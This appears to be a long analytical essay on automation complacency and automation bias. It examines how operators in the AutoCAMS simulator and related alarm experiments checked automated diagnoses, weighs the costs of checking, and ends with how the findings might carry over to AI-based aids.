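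In the first experiment of 2012, the group again didn't report how many of the 24 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely. Of the 18 who accepted it, seven (39 percent) had. Students in that experiment failed to complete roughly a third of their checks on the most complex faults and about one in twenty on the simplest. Manzey and colleagues don't report how complex the planted fault was. If it was complex, 39 percent is about normal and the people who accepted the diagnosis had checked as well as anyone else, but if it was simple, 39 percent is far above normal and skipping checks must have mattered. Since they found no significant difference in scores, at least a few of the 24 had probably checked incompletely too.

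For the 2008 experiment, the number of students who checked completely is missing for the six who rejected the wrong diagnosis. If all six did, then everyone who checked incompletely accepted the diagnosis. If none did, about 70 percent of those who checked incompletely accepted it, slightly less than the rate for the whole group.

The 2011 day group is the only one for which the published figures show how well incomplete checking predicted accepting the wrong diagnosis. All nine students who rejected the diagnosis had opened every necessary item, so every student with an incomplete check accepted it. There were between three and seven such students, depending on how many of the seven errors followed a complete check. Among the students who opened everything, between none of nine and four of 13 accepted the diagnosis. The pattern is striking for a small group, though part of it may come from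 students who finished the list only after they had noticed the contradiction.

An incomplete check can also include a reading that contradicts the diagnosis. In the gas plant, an operator who opens the flow meter, sees gas flowing and never looks at the tank level has made an incomplete check by the necessary score. But she has seen enough to doubt that the valve is blocked, and needs the other readings only to find the real fault. If she still confirms the blocked valve, the skipped tank level did not cause her error. Manzey and colleagues mention that the students who failed to detect the wrong diagnosis in their first experiment had opened "some or all" of the contradictory readings. They don't report which readings the incomplete checkers left out, so we can't say how many of the 13 such errors in the two 2012 experiments came from something a student had not seen.

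### When someone opens everything and still accepts the diagnosis

Excluding the 2011 group and the first training experiment, which lack exact counts, 19 or 20 of 46 errors came after complete checks. That is common enough to need an explanation, because a person who opens all the necessary readings has the evidence against the diagnosis on her screen, though she may have to remember one number while she looks at the next.

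If an operator opens the readings that contradict the aid and still follows it, Skitka and her co-authors would call it discounting. Manzey and colleagues doubted this explanation because of the viewing times in their first experiment. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the students who rejected it spent more time per opened reading than they had on the correct diagnoses, while those who accepted it spent the same time as before. The difference between the two groups was large (d of about 1.1). The researchers reason that the students who caught the error had noticed that the readings did not fit and stopped to think, while the others had carried on with their usual routine.

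The longer times don't prove that slower reading helps people notice a wrong diagnosis. Anyone who rejected the diagnosis also had to work out the real cause and find the order for it in the menu, so their time per reading would probably have gone up even if they had read each number as quickly as everyone else. It is more likely that noticing the error slowed them down, especially as the two groups had worked at the same speed until then.

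The unchanged times of the students who erred are more informative. Someone who sees a contradiction and decides to trust the aid anyway would probably hesitate for at least a few seconds. These students showed no hesitation on average, but that average includes students who had skipped readings, and the paper doesn't give separate times for the 11 who had opened everything. The degrees of freedom also imply that one of the 42 students is missing from the analysis, perhaps because that student opened no readings and so had no time per reading.

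The group therefore gave the students in the second experiment a questionnaire as soon as they had made their decision. The researchers compared the answers with the log and sorted the 11 errors by cause:

| Cause | What the log and the answers showed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | she had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Inattentive reading | she had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
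| Discounting | she had opened them all, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

The student who knowingly followed the aid could not give a clear reason. Three of the four who read inattentively were the ones who reported a standard nitrogen flow when the meter showed a low one. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed he had looked at both.

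Manzey and colleagues compare this "looking-but-not-seeing" to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They cite a simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at the display showing the flight management system's mode and still got the mode wrong. In AutoCAMS, the students had been clicking through the same few readings for up to two hours and had found what they expected nearly every time. They may have started clicking automatically, without reading the values.

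The sorting depends on the order of the questions. The researchers put everyone with an incomplete check into the first category, regardless of what they remembered about the readings they had opened. Some of these six may also have opened the low nitrogen flow reading without taking it in, so inattentive reading could account for more than four errors and incomplete checking for fewer than six.

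#### Lack of skill

The simplest rival explanation is that some students could not interpret the readings, in which case it would be sensible for them to follow an aid with a better record than their own. We can test this against the group without an aid in the first experiment of 2012, where 13 of 14 students diagnosed the critical fault correctly. If the 42 students with an aid had been equally skilled, we would expect about three errors among them. There were 18, and chance would produce a difference this large about 2 percent of the time.

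The students without an aid had more practice, however, having diagnosed 18 more faults by hand than the others by the time they met the critical fault. This could have given them an advantage, but the results of the next block suggest it did not. When everyone diagnosed by hand again, the students who had been using the aid got about as many first orders right as in the opening block and were faster. Even so, the four groups had got between 13 and 19 percent of their first orders wrong in the opening block, so lack of skill may well explain a few of the errors.

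The second experiment had no group without an aid, but all its students had passed a skills test, and random assignment should have spread any weak ones evenly between the groups. Nine students who had not experienced an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with only two who had. So if there were weak students, most of them must have been able to reject the diagnosis when they had a reason to be careful.

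#### Misreading

A student might also misread a number by accident. Such mistakes should be just as common when the aid is right, so students would occasionally misread a normal flow as low and reject a correct diagnosis. In the first experiment, the 42 students with an aid dealt with 756 correctly diagnosed faults, and almost every first order was right. This is evidence against frequent random misreading, but it isn't conclusive, because students may recheck a number only when it contradicts the aid.

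The errors in the second experiment were also not random, since all three students who got the nitrogen flow wrong reported the value that would have been correct if AFIRA had been right. Manzey and colleagues consider confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence in favour of what one already believes, an unlikely explanation for the errors in their first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. But someone who only glances at clear evidence can still report what she expected to see. The three wrong answers seem to have come from both little attention and a strong expectation about what the meter would show.

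#### Forgetting

The students had to recall what they had read only moments later. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, compared with four of the five who accepted it after a complete check. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 experiments.

That comparison shows that the two groups remembered differently, but it is a weaker test of forgetting than it appears. The 77 based their decision on the low flow, and people tend to remember their reasons. The others had no reason to keep the number in mind once they had confirmed the diagnosis. A fairer comparison would be with students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis, but the researchers didn't ask them. If many of those students could not report what they had opened either, poor recall would be normal after any routine confirmation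 and would do little to explain why four people accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Forgetting also can't be the whole explanation, because any forgetting happened after the student had confirmed the wrong diagnosis. If she noticed the low flow and understood what it meant, she knew the diagnosis was wrong when she confirmed it, so she discounted the evidence. If she read the number without comparing it to the standard flow, she hadn't really checked the diagnosis. A student may also have reported a standard flow out of embarrassment, because the sudden questions made her realize that she had missed something and "standard" made her decision look reasonable.

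Inattentive reading is the most plausible explanation for most of the four, given their training, the speed of the questions and the mistake three of them shared. It is less secure as a general finding because, with only 11 errors in all, the true share of knowing errors could be anything from almost none to about 40 percent. The first experiment had 11 errors after complete checks but no questionnaire, so we can't tell how many of those were due to inattention and how many to discounting.

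If attention lies behind both complacency and automation bias, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* holds, the four students who opened every necessary reading had the same problem as the six who skipped one, but one step later. A plant rule that operators must open every necessary reading before confirming a diagnosis would have stopped the six but not the four, who had already complied with it. For them, the software might have to require the value itself, for example by making the operator type in the nitrogen flow before the confirm button works.

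## Is checking less than everything a mistake?

Making operators type in each necessary reading would slow every repair, and almost all the diagnoses they checked would be right. The Berlin scores still use a complete check as the standard. Moray and Inagaki's optimum would also depend on how often the aid is wrong, how much harm a wrong diagnosis does and how much work a check takes.

### What a standard has to include

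Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) present Moray and Inagaki's requirements in their full account of the flight-simulation sampling model, a chapter in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*. To call an operator complacent, researchers must first specify the optimal behaviour as a benchmark, then show that the operator looked less often than that. They must also be able to use the benchmark to identify operators who check too much, since Moray's scheme includes sceptical operators.

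Bagheri and Jamieson tried to meet these requirements with a cost function. Their participants divided their attention among three windows, one for each task, and the modellers added up three costs:

total cost = share of automation failures missed + share of time the aircraft was off target + share of time the fuel was outside its limits

They had operators look at one window at a fixed pace, set by a metronome, to estimate how each cost falls as people look more often. They then searched for the division of looks with the lowest total cost. The best strategy was to look at the automated task about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel task every 8.5 seconds. This strategy was almost the same for reliable and unreliable automation.

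That result follows largely from how they defined the first cost. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which the reliable automation missed two and the unreliable automation seven. Because the cost depends on the share of these failures that the operator overlooks, overlooking both failures of the reliable automation counts the same as overlooking all seven of the unreliable automation. If each overlooked failure added the same amount to the cost instead, the automated task would carry three and a half times as much weight with the unreliable automation, and the best strategy would be to look at the reliable automation less often. Participants with reliable automation did look at it less often, so part of what the model treats as inefficiency would then be a sensible response to how rarely it failed.

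Bagheri and Jamieson chose shares because the experimenters had told participants that the three tasks were equally important, which is a fair reading of the instruction. They also noticed that looking at the same rate is less rewarding when there is seldom anything to find. But their optimum, like the Berlin lists, hardly depends on how often the automation fails. Anyone who thinks a rational operator should check less as an aid proves reliable will reject both standards.

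### When a check pays for itself

For a single diagnosis, the choice comes down to a break-even rule. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis, and c is the cost of the check. Manzey and colleagues did not make this calculation. The one below takes most of its numbers from their first experiment of 2012 and adds some assumptions.

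AFIRA gave 19 diagnoses in that experiment and one was wrong, so p is 1/19, or about 5 percent. Acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes one 60-second repair. The operator has to find the real cause whether she rejects the diagnosis or acts on it and sees the alarm stay red, so that work is not an extra loss. A check takes two to four readings at an assumed three seconds each, or 6 to 12 seconds. Three seconds is at the low end of the published averages for time per parameter, which include more than the reading itself. The calculation also assumes that only time matters, that every second counts the same, that all diagnoses are equally likely to be wrong, and that a complete check always exposes a wrong one.

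On these assumptions, an operator who skips the check loses 60 ÷ 19 = 3.2 seconds on average, while checking takes 6 to 12 seconds. Opening three readings for each of the 19 diagnoses would take her nearly three minutes and save one minute.

The table shows how the answer changes with the loss. The last two columns give the failure rate above which a check is worthwhile.

| Loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis | Average loss per unchecked diagnosis at 1 wrong in 19 | Check of two readings pays above | Check of four readings pays above |
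|---|---|---|---|
| One wasted repair (60 seconds) | 3.2 seconds | 1 wrong in 10 | 1 wrong in 5 |
| One lost hour | about 3 minutes | 1 in 600 | 1 in 300 |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance that a crew member dies | nearly 2 hours | about 1 in 21,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |

The bottom row counts a death as the loss of 40 years and values a second of lost life the same as a second of the operator's time. Many people would value the life more highly, which would strengthen the case for checking. Even at this value and with a small chance of death, an operator should check every diagnosis unless the aid is wrong less often than about once in ten thousand diagnoses.

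The result for wasted time alone is less certain. During the wasted minute the operator may have to control the oxygen or nitrogen by hand, which is harder than clicking on a few readings. If that minute counts double, a two-reading check is just worth making, but a four-reading check still isn't. But checks don't always work, as the errors after complete checks in this experiment show. If a complete check exposed only two out of three wrong diagnoses, the average saving would drop from 3.2 to 2.1 seconds.

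When all diagnoses are equally likely to be wrong and equally easy to check, the operator should, under the rule, check either all of them or none. The students instead opened 93.5 percent of the necessary parameters, which is far too many if only time counts and slightly too few if lives are at stake. Moray would have to call the same behaviour sceptical in the first case and complacent in the second.

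The rule fits one pattern in the data. Students skipped more checks on faults that took more work to verify, as people would if they weighed effort against risk. But a student who cared only about time would have skipped nearly all the checks, so most students must have had some other reason to keep opening the readings.

### The reply from the instructions

The most likely reason for a complete check is that the experimenters had told participants to do one. On this view, anyone who skipped part of it fell short of a standard she knew about. A participant who took the spacecraft story seriously also had reason to use something like the bottom row of the table.

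Participants also couldn't have done the calculation, because nobody had told them p. When p is unknown, a textbook rule called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong as 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n correct ones and no wrong ones. That is one in two at the start, one in five after three correct diagnoses and one in ten after eight. Someone who used this rule and cared only about time would start by checking everything, stop making the checks that took four readings after three or four correct diagnoses, and stop making those that took two after eight or nine. The students had less reason to doubt the aid at the start than the rule assumes, since the researchers had described it as highly reliable and it had made no mistakes during practice.

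So if time is all that matters, an operator who checks less and less after a run of correct diagnoses is learning from the evidence. Manzey and colleagues describe this behaviour as a positive feedback loop and compare it to learned carelessness. It is careless only if an error would be far worse than losing a minute, because then even a thousand correct diagnoses in a row would not justify skipping the check.

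The operator and the organisation may also have different things to lose. The group paid students €70 for completing the study, so a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis probably lost only a little pride. Manzey and colleagues argue that people who have learned the task find it motivating in itself, and the high scores suggest that most students did care. In a real plant, the company pays for a ruined tank but the operator does the extra clicking, so the company can reasonably demand checks that an operator considering only her own effort would reasonably skip.

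A low score is therefore good evidence that someone didn't follow an instruction, but not that she reasoned badly. Nor is the operator always at fault. If a company requires a full check of every alarm and gives one person more alarms than she can check, her low score is due to the staffing. This is the practical concern behind Moray and Inagaki's remark that complacent behaviour may be the fault of poor design.

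Some safety specialists would stop using the word "complacency". Aerossurance describes a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower, who proposed asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk, or saw it and thought it small enough to accept. In terms of the rule, the person may have underestimated p or L, or may have judged both correctly and still found the check not worth the effort. The remedies differ, because experience of the aid failing can correct an estimate of p but won't help someone who already knows how often it fails.

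Aerossurance's account of a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster shows how people can misjudge p. A team of railway workers had walked back from their site safely earlier in the day with trains still running, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. One safe walk gives almost no information about a danger that strikes once in thousands of walks, and here L was a death.

### Learning which readings matter

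The researchers asked operators to check each diagnosis, which doesn't require opening every reading related to it. This affects how to interpret the one clear decline in checking in the Berlin experiments, the fall in the relevant score in the first experiment of 2012. A student who stopped opening readings she didn't need was still doing what the researchers had asked, with less effort. In the rule's terms, she had lowered c and left p and L unchanged, which makes full checking worthwhile in more situations.

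Part of what looks like growing complacency may therefore be skill. If an investigator found that refinery operators with two years' experience opened a third fewer readings than newcomers, she could not conclude that they had become careless without knowing which readings they skipped.

Learning and complacency predict different changes in checking. People who are learning should drop the uninformative readings first, do the same when they diagnose faults by hand, and not go back to those readings after the aid fails. People who are becoming complacent should drop the readings that take the most effort, however informative, and start opening them again after a failure. The fall in the relevant score fits the first prediction. Manzey and colleagues also infer from the students' faster manual diagnoses at the end that they had kept learning about the system while using the aid.

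Other results fit the second prediction. The students with the most automated aid skipped valve tests they needed for certainty, and in the second experiment, students who had seen an early failure opened more of the necessary readings. Learning probably accounts for the larger change in the first experiment, and complacency for the few necessary steps that people left out.

From the same twenty correct diagnoses, an operator can learn both that the nitrogen flow shows whether the aid is right, which the temperature graph doesn't, and that the flow has never contradicted the aid. The first lesson makes her better at checking, but the second may lead her to skip the flow reading or to click on it without taking in the number. Her score wouldn't show this change until she skipped a reading.

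### From the simulator to a control room

Manzey and colleagues regard engineering students as roughly similar to the people who operate such systems, and say that AutoCAMS involves the main mental demands of real supervisory work. They have more doubts about how short the experiments were. The 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts and in teams as well as in individuals, so neither expertise nor teamwork reliably prevents it. That finding is evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show what score a working operator would get.

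Several features of the experiments probably made the students check more than operators do. They had heard the instruction to check that same day, perhaps an hour or two earlier. They knew researchers were studying them and had little time to get bored. The aid was also wrong once in 19 diagnoses, which would be a poor record for commercial equipment. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand diagnoses, a six-second check is worthwhile only when an error is worse than losing 100 minutes. Errors in a refinery are often worse than that, but an operator who has never seen one may not believe it.

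A single planted failure also leaves L almost entirely out of the experiment. Students in the second experiment who accepted the final wrong diagnosis faced no consequences. A real operator who once replaced a sound valve and lost a day's production would know that the aid can be wrong and how serious the consequences can be.

Hiding the readings has the opposite effect, because it makes checks slower. Where instruments stay in view, an operator's eye may go to a needle that is moving towards its limit without any decision to check. Bagheri and Jamieson cite half a second as the shortest look for experienced operators in real tasks, and assume one second for their own novices. At those speeds, two to four readings take one to four seconds instead of 6 to 12. The aid is wrong once in 19 times and the only risk is a wasted repair, but most checks this quick would still be worth the time.

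In some control rooms, a check takes more time and effort than it did in Berlin, because operators may have to call up a page to see a graph or send someone outside to look at a valve. A score from AutoCAMS measures how people check when each reading takes a click and a few seconds. A designer who changes the time or effort a check takes should expect operators to check a different amount.

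## Do the findings hold in other simulators and with AI-based aids?

Nearly all the evidence on checking comes from one simulated plant, one automated aid and one laboratory. Experiments with other tasks and kinds of aid have tested parts of it. Some results agree with the Berlin findings, while others suggest that the high checking scores in AutoCAMS are due in good part to the instructions.

### Wrong advice and no advice

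In 2015 Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok published an experiment with a planted failure, much like the Berlin group's. Participants ran a simulated environmental control system with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. The aid then unexpectedly gave either no advice or wrong advice, and wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, describe this as a significant bias towards following guidance that was incorrect but plausible.

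When the aid goes blank, the operator knows she has to find the fault herself, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like the correct ones before it. The result agrees with the Berlin experiments and the later training study, where misdiagnoses also caused more errors than missed faults. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether people who followed the wrong advice had skipped the evidence or looked at it without using it.

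### A model with a penalty for complacency

Sebok and colleagues used this result in S-PRINT, a program they wrote for NASA. It predicts how astronauts on long missions will perform when an automated system fails and their workload suddenly rises. In its main scenario, an astronaut moves a colleague with a robot arm while monitoring the system that controls the cabin's atmosphere, a job much like the one in AutoCAMS. An aid diagnoses faults in that system and can fail by giving no guidance or a wrong diagnosis.

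The program assigns the aid a penalty for each of three properties and adds the penalties with equal weights. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, sums up the idea behind the first two as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", meaning that the more an aid does and the more reliably it does it, the worse people cope when it fails.

| Property of the aid | The penalty is larger when | Closest result from the Berlin group |
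|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | the aid does more of the work | 6, 7 and 5 of 14 accepted the wrong diagnosis with increasingly automated aids |
| Reliability | the aid is rarely wrong | errors were no more common after twenty correct diagnoses than after five |
| Missing alert | nothing shows that the aid has failed | every wrong diagnosis looked like a correct one, so there was no comparison |

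The Berlin experiments therefore give little support to the first two penalties, though their groups were small. The evidence for both penalties comes from reviews that pooled many experiments, which is better evidence for an average effect than one experiment with 14 people in each group.

The way the program applies the penalties is a bigger problem for studying checking. It adds them up and lengthens the simulated astronaut's task time accordingly. In AutoCAMS, however, an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis may be faster at first than one who catches the error, losing time only later. A model of complacency would have to predict which readings an operator opens before deciding, or at least how likely the operator is to open them.

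Sebok and colleagues also assume that poor sleep combined with routine work can make astronauts complacent. But in the Berlin group's sleep-loss experiment, tired students checked more than rested ones. The review of sleep research that Sebok and colleagues used for their fatigue model may partly explain this result, since it found that tiredness generally harms complex tasks less than simple ones. They suggest that juggling several demanding tasks keeps people alert. However, a long mission would have many quiet weeks, and neither the review nor the one-night Berlin experiment shows what tired people do when nothing happens.

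To validate the program, the researchers compared its predictions with the completion times, errors and workload of people who worked with simulations of the robot arm and the process control system. They looked in most detail at the part of the model that predicts switching between tasks. Sebok and colleagues give no figures for how well the predictions fitted, so their account doesn't show whether the penalties for automation predict what people do.

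### Testing an alarm against the raw data

The Berlin group moved to a different plant and a simpler aid. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students. In a simulated chemical plant, about six containers a minute went through a quality check. An automated system showed a green light if it classified the product as sound and a red light if it did not. The student then let the container pass or sent it for rework. At the same time, the student had to order chemicals by working out the difference between two numbers.

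The system detected 80 percent of the bad containers, but it also gave an alarm for 40 percent of the good ones. The researchers kept these two rates constant and changed only the share of bad containers, which they set at between 5 and 81 percent for different groups. If b is the share of bad containers, then

share of alarms that are true = 0.8b ÷ (0.8b + 0.4(1 − b))

With 5 percent bad containers, this gives 0.04 ÷ 0.42, so about 10 percent of alarms are true. With 81 percent bad containers, about 90 percent are true. The same equipment can therefore give almost useless alarms in a plant where faults are rare and trustworthy ones where faults are common.

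In the first experiment, students could not see any raw data. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Of the 21 students whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time, 16 followed almost every alarm.

In the other three experiments, students could click to open an image of the heat distribution in the container, which was always accurate. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals. In AutoCAMS terms, the necessary set had one item, and the share of alarms checked corresponds to the necessary score. One experiment added a pressure reading, so a full check needed two items and took about 14 seconds. Another added a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The table shows the most common response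 to an alarm.

| Share of alarms that were true | 8-second check | 14-second check | Third task added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | check | check | ignore |
| 30% | check | check | check |
| 50% | check | check | check |
| 70% | check | check | follow without checking |
| 90% | follow without checking | follow without checking | follow without checking |

With the eight-second check, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and students kept checking even when nine alarms in ten were false. The researchers had predicted that people would check most when an alarm was as likely to be true as false, and rarely at either extreme. Instead, students who faced a 10 percent risk of error from following an alarm mostly accepted it, while those who faced the same risk from ignoring one mostly checked.

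#### Did students check too much?

Manzey and colleagues call the checking of mostly false alarms "over-checking" because it took time from the other task. The points students earned allow a rough test. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order for chemicals earned 1.5. The three groups with the fewest true alarms sent about 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the experiment without raw data. The difference of about 14 orders was worth about 21 points.

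Where 10 percent of alarms were true, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm. A student who ignored every alarm would have been right 90 percent of the time, and students who could check were right 98 percent of the time. Turning a wrong decision into a right one was worth four points, so checking gained about 13 points, less than the 21 lost by checking. Where 30 percent were true, there were about 47 alarms, and checking raised correct decisions from 70 to 95 percent. That gained about 47 points, more than twice the loss. So only the group with the least useful alarms seems to have checked too much. The calculation compares different students and uses one average loss for three groups, but it gives the kind of standard that the Berlin diagnosis scores lack. The students could have approximated it, because the researchers had told them how often the system was right.

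#### Why students checked AFIRA more

AFIRA was right in 18 of 19 diagnoses in the first experiment of 2012, a slightly better record than that of an alarm that is true nine times in ten. Students in that experiment opened 93.5 percent of the necessary readings, while students in the 90 percent alarm group left most alarms unchecked. Four or five of the 16 students in the alarm group followed nearly every alarm without checking it, and the rest did so for between 23 and 82 percent of alarms.

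The instructions probably account for much of this difference. Unlike the AutoCAMS participants, the alarm students were not told to check, and they knew the odds and the penalty for an error. An unnecessary rework also took only a couple of clicks, whereas a wrong repair in AutoCAMS wasted a minute. The researchers say the easy response may have made people follow alarms too readily. If this explanation is right, scores above 90 percent come from well-instructed students with a strong reason to comply, and operators left to their own judgement with an equally reliable aid could check far less.

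#### Effort, workload and the green light

As in the diagnosis experiments, people in the alarm studies checked less when checking took nearly twice as long, but the difference between the two experiments accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation. Adding a third task accounted for about 13 percent. In the group with 10 percent true alarms, three of the 12 students with the extra task ignored more than 90 percent of alarms, although they could have checked each one. This suggests that a plant manager may increase checking more by relieving a busy operator of a task than by shortening each check by a few seconds.

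Students could also check a container after a green light, much as an AutoCAMS operator can open readings between alarms. They checked almost no green lights when the system let one bad container in 100 through, but about 40 percent when it let about four through. With the third task, the same change raised the share only to about 9 percent.

These results partly repeat the finding that operators become cautious only about the function that failed. Students for whom 90 percent of alarms were false still relied on the green light, which was right 98 percent of the time. But the researchers could not vary the reliability of alarms and green lights independently. When more containers were bad, alarms were right more often and green lights less often, so the group with the worst alarms always had the best green lights.

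The alarm experiments did not test two other Berlin findings. The system kept making errors, so students never saw a long run of correct outputs that might have made them careless. Checking also gave the answer with certainty, and the researchers treated every check as leading to the right response, so the data can't show whether anyone opened the image without taking it in.

### Alarms that show how sure they are

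AFIRA presented every diagnosis in the same way, whether the evidence for it was strong or weak. An alternative is a likelihood alarm system, which has several grades of alarm, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault". Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while participants did a second task. When participants could check the raw data, they dealt better with both kinds of alarm, but their performance on the second task got worse with ordinary alarms and not with graded ones.

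The likely reason is that people with graded alarms can save their checks for the doubtful cases. With an ordinary alarm, every case looks equally likely to be wrong, so an operator who wants to check half of them has to choose at random. If an aid like AFIRA graded its diagnoses, a low average verification score could reflect good judgement, provided operators skipped checks on the diagnoses most likely to be right. Researchers would therefore have to score each grade separately. The most dangerous errors would be wrong diagnoses that the aid presented as certain, because operators would have the least reason to check them.

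### When only the story changes

The break-even rule predicts that people will check more when an error would do more harm. In AutoCAMS, nobody varied the harm. Wiczorek and Meyer came closer in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, with 72 students at two Israeli universities. The students saw a blurred picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide, with the help of an automated cue, whether it contained a 3. They could give up two points to look at the picture for another three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look that revealed the answer was worth two points whenever the student thought she had more than a one in ten chance of being wrong.

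The experimenters described the task to half of the students as cancer screening with an alarm system, and to the other half as sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions, but students in the cancer version took second looks more often. Most of the difference came from students whose cue was prone to false alarms, and the story accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation. The wording and colours of the cues also differed between the versions, so the imagined danger may not be the only cause. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the spacecraft story, with its crew and failing oxygen supply, encouraged the Berlin students to check.

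Students also took a second look more often when the cue said the 3 was absent than when it said the 3 was present, even when both cues were right 80 percent of the time. Similarly, people in the chemical plant were more willing to risk a needless rework than to miss a bad container. But in the cancer version, students with a cue prone to false alarms frequently rechecked both kinds of cue, which fits less well with the idea that people become cautious only about the kind of output that failed. Wiczorek and Meyer think a general reluctance to overlook a target is the more likely explanation. If so, an AutoCAMS operator should be warier when the aid is silent than when it gives a diagnosis, because confirming a diagnosis at least feels like taking action.

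Students did not change how often they looked again over the two blocks. The Berlin scores for necessary checks were also steady over time, but in both the digit task and the chemical plant, the aid was wrong too often to make anyone complacent.

### What an AI-based aid would change

The experimenters scripted the aids in all of these experiments, deciding in advance how often each aid would be wrong. Unlike a modern AI system, AFIRA and the alarms did not work out their answers from the readings. The results therefore apply to AI-based aids only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some parts of the method than for others.

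The Berlin group could list the readings that settle a diagnosis because AutoCAMS has only nine possible malfunctions. Suppose the gas plant buys a system trained on years of sensor records. It warns that a pump will probably fail within a week, because vibration, temperature and flow have all shifted slightly. Each reading is within its normal range, so none confirms or contradicts the warning. The operator could open forty graphs and still not know whether to replace the pump. She would get a full relevant score for opening them, but nobody could calculate a necessary score, because no set of readings she could interpret would show whether the warning was right.

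The score could still work where the aid's answer refers to evidence that a person can look up. If the plant's aid were a language model, it might explain its diagnosis by stating that the flow behind the valve is zero. The operator would then have a value without opening the meter. If the value is correct, her score of zero understates what she knows. If it is wrong, she has accepted a wrong diagnosis, though she neither discounted a contradictory reading nor failed to look for a reason. Researchers would have to count only the readings she opened at the source and record which values the aid had already quoted to her.

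The aid's errors would also be harder to describe with one number, because an AI system may be almost always right about common faults and often wrong about rare ones. An operator who has seen it diagnose twenty blocked valves correctly has learned little about how it will handle a fault that is new to both of them. If people do become cautious only about the kind of failure they have seen, training that shows operators one of the system's errors might protect them only against errors of that kind. This is a reasonable prediction from the Berlin results, but it wasn't tested there.

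An experimenter could begin by replacing AFIRA in AutoCAMS with an AI-based aid. The nine malfunctions and the lists of necessary readings would stay the same, so any change in the verification score would come from the aid, for instance from its fluent explanations. Open-ended problems would be harder to study. The experimenter could still plant an error and treat the source that would expose it as the necessary set for that case. But this would not measure checking during the long run of correct diagnoses, because they contain no planted error to define what people should have opened.
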